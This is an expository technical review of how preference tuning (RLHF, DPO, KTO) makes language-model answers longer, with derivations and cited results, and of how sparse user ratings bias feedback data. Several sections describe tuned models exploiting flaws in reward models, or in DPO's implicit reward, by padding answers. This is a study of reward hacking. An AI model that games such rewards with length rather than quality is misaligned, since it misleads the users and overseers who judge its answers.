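# Length Drift and Rating Selection Bias in Preference-Tuned Language Models

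## How models are trained on preferences and ratings

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments of its answers, after the model has learned to follow instructions. The judgments come from people or from other models. Some are comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two answers, and others are single clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Developers use this stage to make assistants more helpful and less harmful. But it can change the length of answers without improving them, and click data can represent the few users who rate answers rather than users as a whole.

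ChatGPT was an early case of the length problem. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described the model as "often excessively verbose". The company blamed over-optimisation (training too hard on an imperfect measure of quality) and its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) also reports longer answers from two open models after tuning on MultiPref, a public collection of comparisons by 227 human annotators. Average answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the smaller model and from 310 to 378 in the larger.

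Ferrara and colleagues caution that a longer answer is sometimes the better one, so growth in length is not always a fault. Length drift therefore means only the change in average length that better quality does not explain. The drift can also be downward. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports that answers shrank to a median of 75 characters, when the prompt asked for about 300, after training on pairs in which the preferred answer was mostly the shorter one.

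Users rate few of the responses they receive. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) sampled 372 professional developers who used an in-house coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. The developers produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. Those clicks fell in some 120 conversations, so if each conversation had one developer, at most about 120 of the 372 rated anything. The researchers used the clicks to check another measure of satisfaction and did not train a model on them, but a team that did so would be learning from a minority of its users. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) also cites low rates, of 0.5% to 5%, for language models in commercial use.

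A small sample can still be unbiased if it is random. If Google had picked 200 turns at random and obtained a verdict on each, the share of satisfied verdicts would have been accurate to within about seven percentage points. But users choose whether to rate and which answers to rate, which causes selection bias when the rated answers differ systematically from all the answers users received. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied public conversations with BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that 31% of its users rated, and paid crowdworkers to judge samples of rated and unrated messages. The crowdworkers found 82.5% of the unrated messages good, compared with about 68% of the rated ones after weighting each kind of click by how often users made it. Because crowdworkers judged both groups, the gap comes from which messages users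 chose to rate.

Length drift concerns what the labels and the training procedure reward, while selection bias concerns which labels exist, so fixing one may not fix the other. If every user rated every answer, there would be no selection bias, but a model trained on those ratings would still become wordy if people liked long answers for their length. Even if users had no preference about length, the ratings would misrepresent their opinions if only annoyed users submitted them.

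### Tokens and supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns probabilities to text one token at a time. Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course that the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and that repeating this step produces a whole answer.

A language model usually starts by learning to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns the same task on a narrower set of examples, typically instructions paired with suitable answers. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's trainers wrote such examples by playing both the user and the assistant. Preference tuning starts from the fine-tuned model. Developers keep a frozen copy of that model, called the reference model, and measure later changes against it.

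Some notation makes the role of length exact. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, so that $T$ is the answer's length. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model $\pi$ gives the answer, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Because the model predicts each token from the ones before it, the probability of the answer is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

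$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. No probability exceeds 1, so none of these terms is above zero, and each additional token either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. If every token has probability one half, a 100-token answer has a log-probability of about −69 and a 200-token answer about −139, regardless of the quality of either answer.

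Preference tuning works with a related quantity, the log-ratio. It is the log of the tuned model's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, and it too is a sum over tokens:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The term $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of the single token $y_t$, computed from the probabilities that the two models give that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The log-ratio is positive when tuning has made the answer more likely and negative when it has made the answer less likely. If tuning raises the probability of every token by 1%, a 100-token answer has a log-ratio of about 1 and a 400-token answer has a log-ratio of about 4, even though the change per token is the same.

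### Comparisons and single ratings

A paired comparison consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Annotators may record how strongly they prefer one answer, often on a five-point scale, but training commonly reduces this to a win or loss. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, so both may be wrong.

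Comparisons are also expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor as one of the smaller ones, with deliveries typically spread over six weeks. Paying for comparisons lets the buyer control who judges what. In MultiPref, for instance, four annotators judged each comparison. Some products also show ordinary users two answers and ask which is better. Users can ignore that question, so comparisons can also have selection bias.

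A single rating consists of a prompt, one answer and a label such as thumbs up. Unlike a comparison, it has no built-in baseline. In a comparison, both answers have the same prompt, and so the same topic and difficulty, and usually the same judge, so the choice between them mostly reflects the answers. A thumbs-down on a lone answer may mean that the answer was poor, the question was hard or the user was in a bad mood. A training method for single ratings therefore has to supply its own baseline. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a method. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists whose account of gains and losses inspired it.

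Developers like binary ratings because they are "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect" than comparisons, as Ethayarajh and colleagues put it. Users of a live product produce them in large numbers during ordinary work. Binary ratings also don't require a second answer to the same prompt, which the developer would have to generate and the user would have to read.

### From comparisons to a reward

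To train on comparisons, a developer needs a rule that connects verdicts to some underlying measure of how good an answer is. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952. It supposes that each answer to a prompt has a hidden score, its reward, and that the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$:

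$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance.

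The formula is a simplification. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that it assumes consistent preferences, whereas people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For length, the problem is a different assumption, that every verdict is a noisy but unbiased measure of quality. If annotators share a preference for long answers, collecting more verdicts does not average it out, and it becomes part of the reward. Ferrara and colleagues proved that the verdicts alone cannot show whether an attribute such as length really makes answers better or all annotators are equally biased towards it, because the data look the same in both cases.

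In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model, a network $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ that gives any answer a score. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the set. The loss falls as the reward model scores winners further above losers.

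The developer then tunes the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for straying from the reference model:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

Training maximizes this objective, $J(\theta)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is an average over prompts and the tuned model's answers to them, and $r$ is the reward, normally the score from $r_\phi$. The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals the average log-ratio over the tuned model's answers. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned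 from, and without a restraint the language model may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. For any prompt, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The optimal model $\pi^*$ gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is optimal because the objective for a given prompt can be written as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta \| \pi^*]$. The first term does not depend on the model in training, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$.

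Because of the exponential, a slight preference among annotators can become a strong tendency in the model. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an extra 0.2 of reward raises the probability that an annotator prefers an answer only from 50% to 55%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same 0.2 makes the model $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to produce that answer as an otherwise equal one.

### Direct preference optimisation

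The solution above is hard to use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the sum, and with it a method that needs no separate reward model. They solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a comparison share the prompt $x$, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains involves only probabilities that the two models can compute directly. Write $h_\theta(y)$ for the log-ratio of an answer $y$, that is, the log of its probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ for the average over the comparisons. Putting the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$ then gives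 the loss for direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which is $\beta$ times the result of subtracting the loser's log-ratio from the winner's. For each response, $\beta$ times the log-ratio serves as the reward. When training starts from the reference model, both log-ratios are initially zero, so the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. Training lowers the loss by widening the margin.

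That implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so length affects the loss even when annotators don't prefer longer answers. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, explains that the margin grows with the number of tokens, and that when two answers differ in length, part of the gap between their rewards reflects length rather than quality. KTO also uses the log-ratio, so the same sum over tokens applies when training on single ratings.

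## Why raters and reward models favour longer answers

The people or models that judge answers can introduce a preference for length at the start of preference tuning. A reward model trained on their judgments can exaggerate this preference, and tuning against that reward model can exaggerate it further. Both effects are separate from the DPO loss's own effect on length.

### What raters respond to

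Longer answers are sometimes better. An answer that explains two possible causes of a fault is more useful than one that explains only the first, and a solution with its steps written out is easier to check. But a rater can see that an answer is long without reading it closely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that length can look like thoroughness even when a short answer would be better. OpenAI partly blamed ChatGPT's wordiness on this impression of thoroughness.

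In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared the lengths of winning and losing answers in several large datasets. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two models' answers, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. The gap was wider, at 325 words to 239, when GPT-4 judged answers for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. It was narrower, at 198 to 175, in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that superficial features have less influence when the judge scores specific qualities than when it gives an overall judgement.

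These gaps don't establish a bias, because the longer answers may have been better. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 almost always picked the longer answer to creative questions when the difference in word count was large, but the experiment had no independent measure of which answer was better.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests whether judges favour longer answers for their extra content or for length itself. In 50 pairs, one answer padded out the other without adding facts. In other pairs, the longer answer was more complete. Three language models acting as judges picked the more complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, so they could recognise useful content. They also favoured the padded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where a judge that ignored padding would score zero.

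The evidence on people is more mixed. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers, found that both people and language models slightly preferred longer answers, with people showing a slightly stronger preference. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no such preference in its human or machine judgments, and suggested that differences in experimental set-up might explain why its results differed from earlier work.

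In a more controlled comparison, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between the feature and the verdict was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The models in the study chose the wordier version about 60% of the time. People may therefore favour long answers in ordinary comparisons mainly for their content, and stop preferring them when the extra words add little. The rewrites are imperfect tests, however. One expanded a ten-word sentence about exercise to 41 words but also added a recommended daily minimum of 30 minutes, which some readers would find useful.

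A longer answer can earn a better label because its content is better or because raters favour length itself. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw this second, direct effect as an arrow from length to the label that bypasses the answer's true reward. They warn that collecting more data may even worsen exploitation of this effect.

### From uneven labels to a reward for length

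Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, followed length from the labels through the reward model to the tuned model. They used three public datasets with different kinds of label:

- WebGPT has long answers to general questions, which people compared.
- Stack has answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred.
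- RLCD has conversations with artificial labels. A language model wrote the preferred and rejected answers under different instructions, for example with a request to be unhelpful added for the rejected one.

The longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD, only somewhat more often than chance. The reward models' scores followed length much more closely. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the most balanced labels but the strongest correlation, so label imbalance cannot be the whole explanation.

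Singhal and colleagues tracked how much higher each reward model scored the preferred answer than the rejected one during training. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. In most of the pairs on which it became confident, the preferred answer was the longer one. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually chosen the longer answer. Length is easier to learn from noisy labels than quality is, so a modest preference for longer answers in the labels came to dominate the scores.

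They then removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. On WebGPT this eliminated the positive correlation, but the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On Stack the correlation also disappeared, but accuracy fell only from 70% to 61.9%, so that model had learned something besides length. On RLCD the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62.

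Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same tendency in reward models trained on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They plotted score against length for 4,000 answers and reported correlations of about 0.39, 0.27 and 0.18 for reward models built on three different base models, so the same labels can produce quite different degrees of length bias. They described the correlation as strong, but these coefficients are more modest than that.

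A reward model can also learn a superficial cue from very few examples. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer containing a list from a set of comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. When two answers differed only in whether they used a list, the model chose the one with the list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list was always preferred. The model chose the list 71.5% of the time when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and 77.5% of the time when they made up 0.7%, which was at most about 500 pairs. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

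Zhang and colleagues implanted biases towards lists and bold text, not length, so the result applies to length only by analogy. But every answer has a length, while bold text appeared in only about 2% of the answers in their largest collection, so a consistent preference for length would give a reward model many more examples to learn from.

### How tuning amplifies a small preference

Even a weak reward for length can move a tuned model a long way. Suppose that the reference model's answers to a prompt have lengths $T$ that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 200$ tokens and standard deviation 50, so that the variance $v$ is 2,500. Suppose also that the reward rises by $s = 0.002$ for each token and depends on nothing else, and that $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. Its distribution of lengths, $p^*(T)$,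 is therefore

$$p^*(T) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(T-\mu)^2}{2v}\Big)\exp\!\Big(\frac{sT}{\beta}\Big) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(T-\mu-sv/\beta)^2}{2v}\Big),$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Completing the square gives the second form, which is another normal distribution with the same spread and a higher mean. The shift is

$$\frac{s\,v}{\beta} = \frac{0.002 \times 2500}{0.1} = 50 \text{ tokens}.$$

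The average answer grows from 200 tokens to 250. The share of answers over 300 tokens rises from about 2% to 16%.

The raters behind such a reward would seem almost indifferent to length. Two answers drawn at random from the reference model differ by about 56 tokens on average, which adds 0.11 to the longer answer's reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose the longer answer about 53% of the time, a weaker preference than in any of the three datasets Singhal and colleagues used.

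The KL penalty limits growth in response length but does not prevent it. Adding 50 tokens to the average response raises the reward by 0.1. The divergence between the old and new distributions is 0.5, so with a KL coefficient of 0.1 the penalty is 0.05, half the gain in reward.

In practice a reward also depends on content. If reward and length together follow a normal distribution across the reference model's answers to a prompt, the shift becomes

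$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, T)}{\beta} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_T}{\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_T$ are their standard deviations. The correlation alone does not determine the drift. A reward model with a weak correlation can lengthen answers considerably if its scores are widely spread, if the reference model's lengths vary a lot, or if $\beta$ is small. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make a related point about scale: multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different tuned models.

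Results from Shen and colleagues illustrate both points. Average length grew by only 2% after tuning with the reward model most strongly correlated with length (0.39), but by 34% with the least correlated one (0.18). In a separate test on summarising Reddit posts, they tuned a model with a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ and then with no penalty. Average summary length was 51 with the penalty and 220 without it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries 58% to 42%.

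The formula is only a rough guide because real lengths are not normally distributed, rewards do not rise linearly forever, and training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. The training method also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that training on new answers that the reward model scored during tuning amplified the implanted biases towards lists and bold text more than a single round of DPO on a fixed set of answers did.

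### How much of the improvement was length

Singhal and colleagues measured the effect in full training runs, tuning 7-billion-parameter Llama models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for preference tuning. To isolate the effect of length, they grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared the average reward in each group before and after tuning. An improvement within a group cannot be due much to length, while the rest of the gain comes from answers shifting into longer groups.

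They also replaced the reward model with a formula that knew nothing about content. It gave an answer $1 - |T/L - 1|$, which is highest when the answer's length $T$ equals a chosen target $L$. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The results from Singhal and colleagues were as follows:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before tuning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
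| Average tokens after tuning with the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Average tokens after tuning for length alone | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate over the starting model, length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers, and on RLCD nearly three-quarters did. Stack differed partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before tuning. The WebGPT figure is somewhat uncertain because answers from before and after tuning hardly overlapped in length, which left few comparable cases. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, only 15% of the gain was not due to length.

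The length formula matched the learned reward models almost exactly on win rate. One explanation is that the judge, AlpacaFarm, also favoured long answers. Singhal and colleagues warn that AlpacaFarm, a set of language models that simulate human preferences, may have a length bias. But they also took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, those answers were longer than the length-trained model's, yet won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. So length alone did not determine the judge's choices, and training for length had also changed the answers in some other way. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and led the model to write more descriptive text. When they removed the penalty, answers on the same two datasets became longer still and win rates fell to 53% and 51%.

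The result is therefore ambiguous about quality, since some of the additional length may have been useful. It shows more clearly that the reward models, trained on about 20,000 to 100,000 comparisons, did no better by this measure than a formula based only on length.

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop answers from growing longer during PPO by tripling the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, excluding long answers or penalising length directly. On WebGPT, rescaling cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and the resulting model won 49% of comparisons with the standard one. Tripling the KL penalty cut the WebGPT average to 120 tokens but made no real difference on RLCD, where the average was 97 tokens instead of 94. In theory, it should have cut the growth by two-thirds in both cases. Excluding long answers and penalising length often prevented the reward from rising at all, which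 suggests that the model had few other ways to raise it.

Changing the preference data did more in some cases, but none of the changes worked on every dataset. On Stack, training with the balanced data produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before tuning, and these won 57% of comparisons with the standard model's answers. On RLCD, balancing lowered the win rate to 44%. Adding pairs in which the rejected answer belonged to a different prompt, so that the reward model had to account for relevance, reduced the correlation with length in all three datasets without lowering accuracy. This cut the average answer on WebGPT to 139 tokens, with a win rate of 49%, but did not shorten answers on Stack or RLCD.

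### Reward models in 2026

Developers have since built reward models with length bias in mind. *PIKA* (2025) reports a fairly weak effect over 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. Chosen answers were 7.5% longer than rejected ones, and the correlation between length and score was 0.31. The longest candidate won 30.8% of the time, and *PIKA* concludes that length is not the dominant factor. That seems right, though the longest of five would win only 20% of the time if length were unrelated to score. Longer answers may also have scored higher because they were better, and these figures cannot separate that from length bias.

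In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length with correctness held fixed. They used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and five reward models. One was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and the other four were at or near the top of a current leaderboard. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer, which averaged 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. They measured how often each reward model scored each correct answer above the wrong one. A reward model with no length bias would do this equally often for both correct answers.

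They also measured correlations between length and score on other answers. The table gives the results from Fein and colleagues:

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Correlation across prompts, RewardBench2 | Correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval | Correlation within prompts, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
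| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers when they were of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that was much longer. The four newer models were good at identifying concise correct answers but less accurate when the correct answer was padded. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, not far above chance. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity, and describe it as overcorrection.

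Some dislike of padding is reasonable, since a reader might well prefer the concise solution too. But the newer models more often rank a wrong answer above a correct one because the correct one is wordy. The test is also extreme, since a language model had inflated each solution to nearly three times its original length.

The correlations do not show a simple reversal, since all five models gave higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models. Those figures pool different prompts, however, and some prompts may call for answers that are both longer and better. Tuning depends on how a reward model scores alternative answers to the same prompt, because the optimal model reweights answers within each prompt. Within prompts, the newer models' correlations between length and score were small, at −0.06 to 0.13 on AlpacaEval and almost zero on GSM8K. Singhal and colleagues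 found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023, although with different prompts and answers.

Current reward models therefore seem much less biased towards length than those of 2023, and some penalise heavy padding. Length drift could still be substantial. By the formula above, a within-prompt correlation of 0.13 would lengthen answers by 1.3 standard deviations if rewards had a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta$ were 0.1, and a negative correlation would shorten them. The direction can differ between tasks for the same reward model, as it did for AllenAI's. Attempts to remove the bias also carry risks, since Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a model more overconfident.

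## How direct preference optimisation changes length

Answers may get longer after DPO because the preferred answers in the data are already longer, or because the loss favours length, as its implicit reward is a sum over tokens. The evidence suggests that the data mostly determine whether answers get longer or shorter. The loss, $\beta$ and the amount of training affect the size of the change, and over-training can reverse it.

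### How a length gap enters the gradient

The gradient of the DPO loss shows how each comparison changes the model. Writing $\Delta = \beta h_\theta(y_w) - \beta h_\theta(y_l)$ for the margin, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

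Training moves against the gradient, so each pair pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ weights the pair, starting at one half and shrinking towards zero as the model learns to separate the two answers.

Any feature that differs on average between winners and losers affects the first training step, as Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, proved for a simplified model. Take length as the only feature, and suppose that tuning multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{kT}$ and then rescales. The number $k$ starts at zero, and a positive $k$ favours longer answers. If $D = T_w - T_l$ is the winner's length minus the loser's, the margin is $\beta k D$, and the slope of the loss at the start is

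$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dk}\Big|_{k=0} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[D].$$

If winners are longer on average, training raises $k$ from the first step, and if they are shorter, it lowers $k$. The slope reaches zero, for small margins, when

$$k = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[D]}{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[D^2]}.$$

Now suppose that both answers in each pair are independent draws from the reference model, whose lengths follow a normal distribution with variance $v$. Then $\mathbb{E}[D^2] = 2v$, and multiplying by $e^{kT}$ shifts the average length by $kv$, so

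$$\text{change in average length} = kv = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D]}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, answers therefore grow by ten times the average length gap between winners and losers. In the previous section's example, raters with a slight preference for length would choose winners about 5 tokens longer than losers on average. This gives a shift of $5/0.1 = 50$ tokens, the same as found there. In this idealised case, DPO lengthens answers exactly as much as reinforcement learning on the same preferences would, so the loss adds no length bias of its own.

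Moya and colleagues also trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, but irrelevant details such as lobby size also matched the right choice during training. The model was 92% accurate on similar data and 64% accurate when the irrelevant details favoured the worse hotel. The test was artificial and did not involve length, but it showed the effect outside the simplified model.

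Equal average lengths do not guarantee a neutral result either. Moya and colleagues showed that length can still gain weight if it is correlated with quality across the pairs. The weight can even be negative. Suppose winners and losers have the same average length, but the clearest winners tend to be long. A model that rewards quality would then favour length more than the data support, so the best fit penalises length.

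### The sum over tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the loss itself also depends on length. Suppose tuning has given two answers, of 100 and 300 tokens, a log-ratio of 0.02 per token. The loss sums these log-ratios, so the totals are 2 and 6. With $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards differ by 0.4, and the implied probability of preferring the longer answer is $\sigma(0.4)$, or about 60%. If the loss used the average per token, the rewards would be equal and the probability would be 50%.

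Lu and colleagues therefore argue that the reward is overestimated for a longer winner, which contributes more to the gradient, and underestimated for a shorter winner, which contributes less. The gradient supports only part of this argument. The pair's weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is 0.40 if the 300-token answer won and 0.60 if the 100-token answer won, so the weight favours the pair with the shorter winner.

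Length can still increase the rest of the gradient, for losers as well as winners, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is also a sum over tokens. At the start of training, swapping the winner and the loser exactly reverses the gradient, so with random labels the gradients would cancel on average, whatever the lengths of the answers. The sum can therefore magnify a preference for length in the labels, but it cannot create one from random labels.

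The direction also depends on the sign of the log-ratios. DPO only needs to widen the gap between winner and loser, so it can make both less likely. If the log-ratio in the example were −0.02 per token, the totals would be −2 and −6, and the 60% preference would be for the shorter answer.

DPO sums log-ratios over tokens because its derivation requires the probability of the whole answer, not an average per token. At the exact optimum, two equally good answers to a prompt have the same total log-ratio regardless of length, so the change per token is smaller in the longer one. A length effect arises when training falls short of that optimum, for example because it changes token probabilities by similar amounts in short and long answers.

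Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, makes a case for averaging instead. If a language model labels the data and its reward is proportional to length, dividing by length removes that bias. Malladi calls the derivation "hand-wavy" and acknowledges working backwards from the idea of averaging. If the labeller's reward does not grow in proportion to length, dividing by length introduces a different distortion.

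### Length on the model's own answers

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how far DPO lengthened answers. They trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two sets of human comparisons. HH contains Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. In HH, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

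For each dataset, they trained models with $\beta$ at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, then sampled 256 answers per model. The tuned models wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers. By the formula above, the 3.9-token gap in HH would add about 8, 39 and 78 tokens at the three settings. So a 5% gap in the data could nearly double answer length at the smallest $\beta$.

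The gap may not explain the whole increase in length, however. In an HH run with $\beta = 0.1$, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), and they kept growing. The formula gives an increase of only about 50%, but it is rough here because the lengths in HH are far from normally distributed and the pairs did not come from Pythia.

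GPT-4's verdicts suggest that much of the extra length did not improve the answers. The standard model's win rate peaked in that first tenth of an epoch and did not improve as answers grew further. A version trained with a length penalty in the loss improved throughout two epochs, and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. This result is more convincing because GPT-4 has often favoured longer answers.

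Park and colleagues then looked for the cause in the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset. On answers that the tuned models had written, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward (a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68). They concluded that DPO exploits errors in its implicit reward outside the training data, much as reinforcement learning exploits errors in a separate reward model.

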